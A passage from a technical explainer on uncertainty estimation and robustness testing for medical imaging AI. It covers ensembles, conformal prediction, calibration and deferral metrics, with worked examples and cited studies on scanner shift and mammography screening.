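| Mean | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Mean of the five entropies | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.225 |
| Difference | 0.055 | 0 | 0.348 |

For the first patient, the five outputs add up to 3.70, so their mean is 0.74. They differ from the mean by 0.18, 0.11, 0.04, −0.14 and −0.19. The squares of these differences average 0.0204, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, 0.14.

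All three patients have the same mean, so a doctor who saw only "74%" couldn't tell them apart. The last three rows are the usual way to split the total uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For the second patient, the networks all output the same intermediate probability of disease, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric under the formula. For the third, three networks output a probability near one and one outputs a probability near zero, so most of the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

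The networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong. If all five networks had learned to treat surgical ink as a sign of cancer, they would classify a harmless mole with ink around it as cancer, and the spread of their predictions would be near zero.

The main burden is training and storing several networks. Jebeli and colleagues greatly reduced it by training only five final layers on top of one shared network. But if the shared network has lost the detail that reveals a disease, none of the five layers can recover it, and they may all give the same wrong answer.

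**Test-time augmentation.** The software makes altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it slightly or changing its brightness, and runs the unchanged model on each. It works like a small stress test on a single patient, except that nobody knows the right answer. For segmentation, the software has to undo any movement before it compares the outlines. If A is an alteration, f the model and x the image, each prediction is

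$$y^{(n)} = A_n^{-1}\big(f(A_n(x))\big)$$

so an outline from a copy turned by 10 degrees gets turned back by 10 degrees.

The developer has to choose alterations that shouldn't change the diagnosis. Flipping a photograph of a mole is harmless, but flipping a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side, which is a real abnormality. Developers often reuse the alterations from training, as in the radiotherapy study. A network that has learned to ignore those alterations may give nearly identical answers for every copy, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Dropout and augmentation can also produce different uncertainty estimates for the same image. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) explains that this is because dropout varies the network's weights, while augmentation varies its input.

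Models such as SAM and MedSAM outline whatever a user marks with a box or a few points. This adds a source of variation, because two radiologists will rarely draw the same box. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* suggests running the model with several plausible boxes and measuring how much the outlines differ.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in one pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced this approach for classifiers in 2018. Instead of a probability, the network outputs an amount of evidence e for each of the C classes, which can be any number from zero up. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The prediction and its uncertainty are

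$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1 \qquad\qquad p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_k \alpha_k} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{C}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

Suppose a two-class network outputs evidence of 8 for disease and 0 against. The α values are 9 and 1, so the probability of disease is 90% and the uncertainty is 2/10, or 0.20. With evidence of 80 and 8, the probability is still 90%, but the uncertainty falls to 2/90, or 0.02. With no evidence, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty is 1.

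This suits a scanner or an emergency department that needs an immediate answer, but the developer has to train the network with a special loss function, so the method can't simply be added to a finished product. The word "evidence" can also mislead, because it refers to another number that the network has learned to output, not a count of similar patients in the training data. For an image from an unfamiliar scanner, that number can be wrong in the same way as a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* warns that single-pass methods in general may give no adequate signal when the scanner or the anatomy differs from the training data.

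### From pixels to one number per patient

A segmentation model produces a probability for every pixel, so these methods also produce an uncertainty for every pixel. A map of these uncertainties can show a radiologist which part of an outline to check. But to send the most uncertain scans to a radiologist first, a hospital has to turn each map into a single number.

Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal average the entropy over all the pixels in a slice. On average, background makes up 99% of each slice in their data, and if the model has no difficulty with the background, it brings every average close to zero. Here are two invented slices of 128 by 128 pixels, with no uncertainty outside the areas described:

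| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted tumour | 164 pixels | 2,000 pixels |
| Uncertain area | The whole tumour, entropy 0.60 | 300 pixels along the edge, entropy 0.50 |
| Average over the slice | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Average over the predicted tumour | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Highest single pixel | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Patient A needs a second look because the model gives only about a 71% probability that there is any tumour. Patient B has an obvious tumour with a slightly blurred edge, as most tumours have. Averaging uncertainty over the whole slice ranks B as more uncertain, mainly because a large tumour has a long edge. Averaging it over only the predicted tumour ranks A as more uncertain, which is more sensible.

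Averaging uncertainty over the predicted tumour fails when the model misses a tumour completely, because there is no predicted area to average over. The highest uncertainty in any single pixel would still give a warning if the model had given the missed area a tumour probability of, say, 40%. But one noisy pixel can produce a high maximum, so this rule may raise many false alarms. Averaging the most uncertain 1% of pixels is a compromise.

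Most scans have many slices, so someone must also choose how to combine the uncertainty estimates across slices. If one slice in 40 is badly wrong and the others are fine, averaging over the slices will hide the error, just as averaging over the pixels hid the small tumour.

Developers can also compare whole outlines instead of individual pixels. If five networks put a tumour's volume at 18, 20, 21, 22 and 29 ml, the mean is 22 ml and the standard deviation is 3.7 ml, which a doctor planning radiotherapy can interpret directly. Outlines in different places can have similar volumes, so it is useful to report the average Dice overlap between pairs of outlines as well. A report of an uncertainty test on a segmentation model should state which rule it used, because the same maps can pass under one rule and fail under another.

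### Split conformal prediction

None of these numbers comes with a guarantee. A standard deviation of 0.14, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead, and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The split version works with any finished classifier:

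1. Set aside n calibration cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on each case and calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose the error target α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off q is the score in position k, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
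4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no more than q.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.70. The set for a new patient then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a skin lesion a 45% probability of being melanoma, 40% of being a harmless mole and 15% of being a keratosis, the set contains melanoma and mole. If it gives a 90% probability of a harmless mole, the set contains only mole, and the smaller set means less uncertainty.

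The cut-off works because the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis, when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, provided the new patient is no different in kind from the calibration patients. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

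In symbols, if X is the new image, Y its correct diagnosis and C(X) the set, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

or an average coverage of at least 90% in this example, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Exchangeable means that shuffling the new and old cases together would make no difference to the probabilities, as when all of them are random draws from the same patients. A new scanner can break this condition. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, warn that practitioners can easily overlook another way to break it, which is a change in how common each diagnosis is.

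The average is over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over patients, but a hospital calibrates only once. With 99 cases, its actual coverage could reasonably be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

The method takes very little computation, since the software processes each image only once and compares the result with the cut-off. Its main drawback is that it requires labelled cases that the developer can't also use for training.

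### What an average coverage of 90% leaves open

Suppose a hospital uses the method on 1,000 skin lesions, of which 900 are benign and 100 malignant. The sets include the correct answer for 95% of the benign lesions, or 855, and for 45% of the malignant ones, or 45. Average coverage is therefore 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but the sets for 55 of the 100 malignant lesions leave out the correct answer. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real skin images, with coverage above the target for common moles and below it for melanoma.

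The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets either. With two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both is always correct and tells the doctor nothing. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two systems that each have 90% coverage:

| | One diagnosis, correct | One diagnosis, wrong | Both diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second system | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Two methods can both have 90% coverage even if one could be useful and the other gives a single diagnosis to only one patient in ten and is wrong every time it does. A claim of 90% coverage should therefore come with the share of patients who got a single diagnosis and how often that diagnosis was right.

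Class-wise calibration is the usual way to address the missed cancers. The developer calculates one cut-off from the malignant calibration cases and another from the benign ones, then uses each to decide whether to include that diagnosis in a patient's set. Average coverage is then at least 90% within each class. This guarantee holds even if cancer becomes more or less common, as long as malignant and benign lesions each look the same as before. However, more patients with benign lesions will have "malignant" in their sets.

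Each class now needs enough cases of its own. To use the 90th of 99 scores for malignant lesions, the developer needs 99 malignant cases, or about 990 lesions in a random sample where one in ten is malignant. With fewer than nine malignant cases, position k doesn't exist for a 10% error target, so every set has to include "malignant" to keep the guarantee.

Extending the same protection to patient groups requires many more cases. Seven skin diagnoses, two sexes and three age groups make 42 combinations, and 99 cases for each comes to 4,158. Some combinations may be too rare for any one hospital to collect enough cases. Mehrtens and colleagues add that there is debate over whether anyone with that many labelled cases should use them to improve the classifier instead.

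## Checking whether uncertainty estimates catch errors

An uncertainty estimate is one more output of the model. It can be wrong like any other output, so developers have to test it on cases with known answers. Three questions matter, and each has its own measures:

| Question | Measure | What a good result allows |
|---|---|---|
| Do the stated probabilities match how often the model is right? | Calibration error, Brier score | A doctor can take "80%" at face value |
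| Do wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones? | Error-detection AUC | The software can put doubtful cases at the top of the list |
| Does deferring uncertain cases leave fewer errors? | Error rate against the share of cases kept | The model can handle the remaining cases with less checking |

A model can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

### Are the probabilities right on average?

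Confidence here means the probability that a model gives to its own answer. For N cases in S confidence bins, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_s - \text{confidence}_s\right|$$

Suppose a model has an average confidence of 98% on 600 cases and gets 570 of them right, or 95%. On another 400 cases, its average confidence is 90% and it gets 330 right, or 82.5%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.075, or 0.048.

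A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving everyone the average probability. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, the model can give each patient a 10% chance of having it.

The Brier score catches this. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

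$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The model that gives every patient a 10% risk of disease has a Brier score of 0.090, where lower is better. Another model gives 80% to 100 patients, of whom 80 have the disease, and about 2% to the other 900, of whom 20 have it. This second model is just as well calibrated, but it scores 0.036 because it better separates patients with the disease from those without it.

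Two versions of the Brier score are in use. Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of classes, but *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) doesn't, so the same two-class predictions score 0.036 under the first version and 0.071 under the second. The score is also hard to interpret when a disease is rare. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, a model that gives every woman a probability of zero scores 0.005, which looks excellent. Testers should therefore also report the score of a model that always gives the average probability, for comparison.

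In segmentation, the calibration error depends heavily on which pixels are counted. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, count only the area in and just around the predicted and true tumour, because easy background pixels would otherwise dominate the average. They report calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.08 on brain MRI, while Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal report 0.003 on clean images. The latter images are simulated and therefore easier, but much of the difference probably comes from including the background.

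### Are wrong answers ranked as more uncertain?

The error-detection AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. At 0.5, the uncertainty gives no information about errors. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more certain when it is wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues stress that ranking and calibration are independent. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is zero but its error-detection AUC is 0.5. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUC is a perfect 1, but its 98% scores are miscalibrated because every answer that receives one is wrong.

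A model's error-detection AUC can also rise because the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and has an AUC of 0.80. A new version makes the same 100 errors with the same uncertainty, plus another 100 with extremely high uncertainty. The AUC rises to about 0.90, because it is an average over the errors and the new ones are easy to detect. This matters when comparing methods such as dropout, which change the model's answers as well as its uncertainty. A report that gives this AUC should also give the model's accuracy.

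The way the tester stores the results can also affect the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues found that very high scores were rounded to a probability of exactly 1, so those answers could no longer be ranked by certainty. For a transformer that classified tissue slides, the AUC was 0.964 with 64-bit numbers and 0.886 with 16-bit numbers, which take up less disk space.

### Does deferral leave fewer errors?

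To test deferral, the tester sets a limit t on the uncertainty u and defers every case above it. If e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{u_i \le t\} \qquad\qquad \text{error rate among those kept} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{u_i \le t\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{u_i \le t\}}$$

Many papers call the share kept "coverage" and the error rate "risk". "Coverage" is confusing because conformal prediction uses the same word for how often a prediction set contains the right answer.

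Here is an invented example in which a hospital defers the 200 least certain of 1,000 cases, on the scanner the developer used and then on a new one:

| | Familiar scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before deferral | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Wrong answers among the 200 deferred | 60 | 50 |
| Expected if the hospital deferred 200 cases at random | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers among the 800 kept | 40 (5%) | 150 (18.75%) |

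On the familiar scanner, deferral removes three times as many errors as chance would. On the new scanner, it removes only slightly more than chance, and nearly one in five of the remaining answers is wrong. The radiologists who read the deferred cases would see 50 of the model's mistakes, down from 60 on the familiar scanner, and might conclude the model was doing well. The hospital can find the other 150 only by checking a sample of the cases the model kept.

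A low error rate among the kept cases doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimate works. A model that is wrong on 3% of cases would meet a 5% limit even if the hospital deferred cases at random. Testers should also report sensitivity and specificity for the kept cases, because a 5% error rate is much worse than it sounds if 35 of the 40 errors left on the familiar scanner are missed cancers.

In this example the share of cases deferred is fixed, but software often uses a fixed uncertainty limit instead. If the new scanner raised the uncertainty estimate for every image, the same limit might defer 450 cases, and the radiologists might not have time to read them. Test results from the new scanner therefore need to include the share of cases kept as well as the error rate.

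Researchers often average the error rate on the kept cases over every possible share kept. This average is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it because it reflects both how many errors the model makes and how well the uncertainty estimates rank them. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) finds that AURC can behave in unintended ways and proposes a replacement, AUGRC, which counts undetected errors as a share of all cases instead of the kept ones.

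A single confident mistake can dominate the AURC, which averages the error rates from keeping only the most certain case, then the two most certain, and so on up to all cases. Suppose a model gets one of ten cases wrong. If the wrong answer is the most certain of the ten, the AURC is 0.29. If it is the second most certain, the AURC falls to 0.19. Moving the error from ninth to tenth place lowers the AURC by only 0.01. Under AUGRC, each move of one place lowers the score by the same 0.01. Few hospitals would keep only the most certain 10% of cases, where an error raises the AURC most. For a particular hospital, the error rate at the share of cases it plans to keep is more useful than either average.

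### Classifiers on unfamiliar data

In an influential early test of uncertainty under distribution shift, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on everyday photographs altered with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling, which corrects the probabilities with a single number, gave good calibration on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose considerably as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the size of a single network didn't have the same effect, so more computing power alone doesn't explain the advantage.

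Jaeger and colleagues included one medical data set in their much broader comparison: tissue slides, with test images from familiar hospitals and from an unseen one. These are some of their AURC values, written as percentages:

| Network | Source of the uncertainty | Familiar hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | The network's own probability | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional | Average over dropout passes | 0.7% | 15.1% |
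| Convolutional | A score trained for abstaining | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| Transformer | The network's own probability | 0.009% | 6.3% |
| Transformer | Average over dropout passes | 0.005% | 30.4% |

A developer who relied on results from the familiar hospitals would pick the abstention score for the convolutional network and dropout for the transformer. At the unseen hospital, each had the worst result in the table for its network. The AURC doesn't separate the increase due to extra errors from the increase due to worse ranking, but either way patients would be exposed to the undetected errors.

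Across all their data sets, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature consistently beat the network's own probability. They also looked for the expected advantage of measures of epistemic uncertainty over measures of aleatoric uncertainty on shifted data, and didn't find it.

A follow-up with only biomedical images looked at silent failures, which are wrong answers that come with high confidence. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine uncertainty scores on four tasks. The table gives the AURC for the simplest score, the classifier's own probability:

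| Task | Same source | Degraded images | Other sites or batches | Other types of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | 8.2% | Not tested | 12.1% |

For skin lesions, the results depended heavily on the kind of shift. The classifier performed well on images from other clinical centres. But when the researchers kept keratosis-like lesions out of training and then tested on them, the average error rate was close to 50%. The best of the nine scores on those lesions reached 45.5%, barely an improvement.

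Dropout gave the best results overall, but the gains were small. On chest X-rays from other sources, for example, it lowered the AURC from 23.1% to 22.1%. It improved results on X-rays that the researchers had brightened but worsened them on those they had darkened. Another score beat all the others on skin images from one clinical centre but did poorly at a second. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can reliably prevent silent failures. Their results also mean that a good result at one new hospital is weak evidence that a score will work at the next.

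### Segmentation on degraded and unfamiliar scans

Shet and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates of a deep ensemble of three networks on brain MRI scans from 271 patients left out of training. They degraded the scans with simulated effects including noise, blur, uneven brightness (a bias field) and changes in contrast. Under the strongest bias field, a single network's average Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882. Its calibration error rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement between the three networks rose by 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under the strongest blur.

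The averages don't quite establish Shet and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement is the more sensitive indicator of a shift in an individual case. If disagreement commonly varies twofold between ordinary patients, nobody could spot a 23% rise in one of them, although it might show up in the average over a week of scans. A larger rise also doesn't mean that uncertainty is highest where the errors are. The AUC for using the networks' confidence to find wrongly labelled voxels fell from about 0.87 to 0.86 as the images got worse.

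The same researchers entered an ensemble of five networks in a challenge that scored it on 450 scans for which they had no reference segmentations. The average Dice for the whole tumour was 0.875, compared with 0.925 for single networks in their own tests, and the ensemble often missed small separate lesions. An uncertainty estimate should flag such errors, but the challenge didn't return the data the researchers needed to check whether it would have.

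Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal looked at whether dropout uncertainty could identify failed slices, which they defined as those with a Dice score below 0.65. They used 120 tumour slices from simulated patients, at the third of five severity levels:

| Degradation | Average Dice | Calibration error | Error-detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.101 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.025 | 0.843 |
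| Blocked-out patches | 0.793 | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.039 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.064 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.030 | 0.109 |

Noise and defocus blur gave similar calibration errors, 0.025 and 0.030, but failed slices tended to have higher uncertainty than successful ones under noise and nearly always had lower uncertainty under defocus blur. Deferring the most uncertain blurred slices would therefore have kept nearly all of the failures. The study's summary reports only the ranking score for noise, 0.843.

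Some of the low values are based on very few failures, and the slices come from at most ten simulated patients, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the pattern has a plausible explanation, since averaging uncertainty over the whole slice gives small tumours low scores, and small tumours are also the easiest to miss when the image is blurred.

The researchers tested deferral only on clean images. The average Dice was 0.990 for all slices and 0.994 for those that remained after a quarter were sent to a specialist. None of the 120 clean slices in the uncertainty test had failed, so deferral had little to catch, and the result doesn't show how well deferral would work on noisy scans.

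Real changes of scanner and hospital give better evidence. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) used data including heart MRI from scanner makers absent from training, and prostate MRI and COVID-19 CT from new institutions. The most consistent method was to train five networks, average the Dice overlap between every pair of their outlines, and treat a low average as a warning. Doing the same with outlines from repeated dropout passes came a close second and needs only one trained network. Averaging a single network's uncertainty over all pixels, which is common practice, was often close to useless.

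Methods that learn to predict failures were less dependable. Several did well on most data sets but poorly on the prostate scans, perhaps because they had only 26 training cases. Some of the prostate scans from other hospitals used a coil inside the rectum, which changes the image drastically, and none of the training scans did. The five networks produced very different outlines on many of these scans, so the failures were detectable.

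In one kidney CT, however, all five networks outlined masses beyond the kidneys and a kidney that wasn't there. Their outlines overlapped so much that the error would have gone unnoticed.

Zenk and colleagues also show why rank correlation is a poor summary of such results. If the outlines of four scans have errors (1 minus Dice) of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72, and uncertainty ranks them perfectly, the Spearman correlation is 1. Swapping the ranks of the two best outlines lowers it to 0.8, and so does swapping the two worst. The first swap could cause a hospital to accept a bad outline in place of a good one, while the second hardly matters because the two errors are almost equal.

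### Why an unfamiliar image is not the same as an error

Another safeguard is a detector for images that differ from the training data. A common version uses the network's internal features, a list of numbers z that describes each image. The developer calculates the average μ of these lists over the training images, and their covariance Σ, which captures how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is

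$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

and the software flags the image if d is above some limit. This needs no labels for the new images, and it can work even when the model's own probability is very confident.

But an unfamiliar image may be easy to read, and a familiar one may be hard. Suppose a model reads 1,000 images from its home hospital and 1,000 from a new one, with these results:

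| | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 900 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar images | 850 | 150 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 1,000 from the new hospital and none from the old one. It would catch 150 errors but cause 850 unnecessary reviews, and it would miss all 100 errors at the old hospital. Its AUC would be 1 for detecting unfamiliar images but only about 0.56 for detecting errors.

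Zenk and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method came first on most of their data sets at recognising scans from a different source, but wasn't among the best at finding bad outlines. Jaeger and colleagues similarly found that methods designed to detect unfamiliar images had an advantage mainly with images from a completely different context. The network's own probability was better for subtler changes.

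Such a detector is still useful for images that the model cannot read correctly, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, or a scan showing a disease that isn't among its possible answers. The model's own probability often fails to identify these images. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters, and most methods still gave confident answers. A hospital can also treat a rise in the number of flagged images as a sign that a scanner or its software has changed. Neither use is evidence that the detector finds ordinary diagnostic errors, which has to be tested separately.

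### What local recalibration can and can't fix

A hospital with its own labelled cases can check whether the developer's probabilities are still accurate for its patients, and correct them if they aren't. Conformal prediction produces sets of diagnoses meant to contain the right one at a given rate, and the hospital can check this by counting how often they do. If the target is 90% and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 168 of 200 local patients, local coverage is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 88%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital can calculate a new cut-off from these patients, but it needs different patients to test that cut-off.

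Recalibration may not improve deferral. In the earlier example, the model is right on 80% of cases from the new scanner. If its average confidence on those cases is 94%, temperature scaling on local cases could lower that average to 80% and might bring the calibration error close to zero. But in a two-class model that picks the more probable class, scaling doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so the same cases would be deferred and 150 errors would remain among the 800 kept.

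If the hospital instead defers every case below a fixed confidence, such as 85%, recalibration lowers the confidences and so sends more cases to the radiologists. They catch more errors, but only by reading more images. To catch more errors without deferring more cases, the hospital needs an uncertainty estimate that ranks cases more accurately by their chance of error.

### When doctors read the deferred cases

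Radiologists can also misread the cases a model defers to them. Suppose they misread 30 of the 200 deferred cases from the familiar scanner. Together with the model's 40 errors on the other 800 cases, that makes 70 errors, compared with 100 for the model alone. But if the radiologists would have made only 60 errors by reading all 1,000 cases themselves, using the model saves them 800 readings and adds 10 errors. A deferral study should therefore compare the combination with radiologists alone as well as with the model alone.

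*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) simulated this for mammography, using past German screening examinations. The AI decided cases with a clearly low or clearly high cancer score, and the radiologist's original decision stood for the rest. On external data, the AI handled 63% of examinations, and the combination's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the average radiologist's and its specificity 1.0 point higher. The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologist. However, the radiologists had made their decisions while reading a normal mix of cases, and they might read differently if given only the difficult ones.

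The cancer score itself determined which cases went to the radiologist, not a separate estimate from dropout or an ensemble. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) relies even less on uncertainty. Its system, CoDoC, learns from past cases at which AI scores the clinicians were more often right than the AI, so it can defer a case on which the AI is confident if clinicians have done better in that range. On past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers. What it learns depends on the clinicians as well as the AI, so a hospital with different readers may need to retrain it.

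Prospective studies have mostly used the AI's cancer score too. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, two radiologists read the examinations with the highest risk scores and one read most of the others. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and required 44% fewer readings. An uncertainty rule would have sent borderline examinations to the second radiologist instead of those the AI was sure were suspicious. The radiologists in MASAI also saw the AI's marks on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the way it assigned readings. Its results are good evidence for that screening procedure, but they don't show that deferring the cases with the highest dropout or ensemble uncertainty would help patients.

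## How well test results predict performance in clinical use

Testers run robustness tests to predict how a model will perform on future patients. If a test uses simulated images, its results have to predict performance on real images from another scanner or hospital, and performance on those real images has to predict performance in everyday clinical use. Few studies check either step. The best evidence on the first step comes from chest X-rays and mammograms, and the best evidence on the second comes from photographs of the retina.

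### From simulated changes to real scanners

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images from one scanner and measured how their performance changed on real images from another. They then checked which simulated images had best predicted that change. Some classifiers were trained to detect pneumonia in PadChest chest X-rays taken on Philips and IDC scanners. Others were trained to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density.

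Besides images from its own scanner, each classifier received three kinds of test image:

- Simple perturbations of the familiar images, with altered gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur, each at one fixed strength.
- Generated images that imitate how the other scanner would have shown the same patient. A network encodes the image, replaces the scanner's name with that of the other scanner, and rebuilds the image from the same code.
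- Real images from the other scanner. The researchers matched these to the familiar ones on pneumonia and age, or on breast density.

Stammel and colleagues trained nine classifiers for each change of scanner, using three network designs with three random seeds each. They also trained X-ray classifiers on one sex and tested them on the other, and changed sex and scanner together. In the table, r is the correlation between the predicted and real changes in performance. Kendall's τ is the share of classifier pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The last column shows how often the generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall.

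| What changed | Best simple perturbation | Generated images | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | r = 0.30, τ = 0.13 | r = 0.93, τ = 0.49 | 100% |
| Patients' sex (X-ray) | r about 0.47, τ at most 0.36 | r = 0.85, τ = 0.70 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex (X-ray) | r = 0.44, τ = 0.43 | r = 0.95, τ = 0.83 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | Weaker than generated images | r = 0.69, τ = 0.53 | 96% |

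Classifiers trained on IDC images did much worse on Philips images, and the simple perturbations underestimated the loss. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images than on Philips images. The perturbations didn't predict that improvement, which isn't surprising, since blurring an image is unlikely to show that another scanner's images are easier to classify.

Predicted losses can correlate strongly with real losses and still be too large or too small. The next table gives the average gap between the predicted and real changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The X-ray figures use average precision, a ranking measure that suits rare findings, and the mammography figures use AUC.

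| Real images from | Closest simple perturbation | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Philips (X-ray) | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| IDC (X-ray) | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| Senograph 2000D (mammography) | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Lorad Selenia (mammography) | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Clearview CSm (mammography) | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The generated images predicted the loss far more accurately than the simple perturbations for two of the five scanners. Blur was slightly more accurate for IDC, and all five simple perturbations were more accurate for Lorad Selenia, probably because the real change there was small and the perturbations had little effect. For the Senograph 2000D, the generated images understated the loss. With a typical error of 0.031, a predicted loss of 0.01 could easily be a real loss of 0.04, so a developer with a limit of 0.03 could pass a model that should fail.

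The correlation of 0.93 pools two scanners, which makes it look more useful for choosing a model than it is. If a test correctly predicted that all nine classifiers would improve on IDC images and get worse on Philips images, but ranked the nine at random within each group, its τ would average 0.53. This is because 81 of the 153 possible pairs compare classifiers from different groups and would all be in the right order, while the other pairs would cancel out on average. The generated images scored 0.49. They predicted which scanner would reduce performance, but there is no sign that they predicted which of nine similar classifiers would perform best on it. They did better when the patients' sex changed, because a τ of 0.70 is possible only if they also ranked some classifiers correctly within a group.

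The study is a preprint, and Stammel and colleagues tested each perturbation at only one strength. A stronger or weaker blur might have followed the real changes more closely. The classifiers shared designs, training data and test images, so the 18 results contain less information than 18 independent ones would, and the researchers therefore give no p-values. The matched Philips set had only 121 images with pneumonia. No radiologist checked whether the generated images were realistic.

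For a hospital, the biggest limit is that the generator had learned from images taken on the target scanner, so the method can't predict performance on a newly released scanner. Those images are much easier to collect than a labelled test set, though, because they need no diagnoses. Another limit is that the images from both X-ray scanners came from the same public collection, so the study doesn't show how well the method predicts performance after a move to a different hospital.

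### Identical training, different results on a new camera

The difficulty of choosing between similar classifiers comes from underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues tested on two medical imaging systems. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used to start the final stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on 3,712 ordinary test images. The AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training, and the smaller number of images didn't easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

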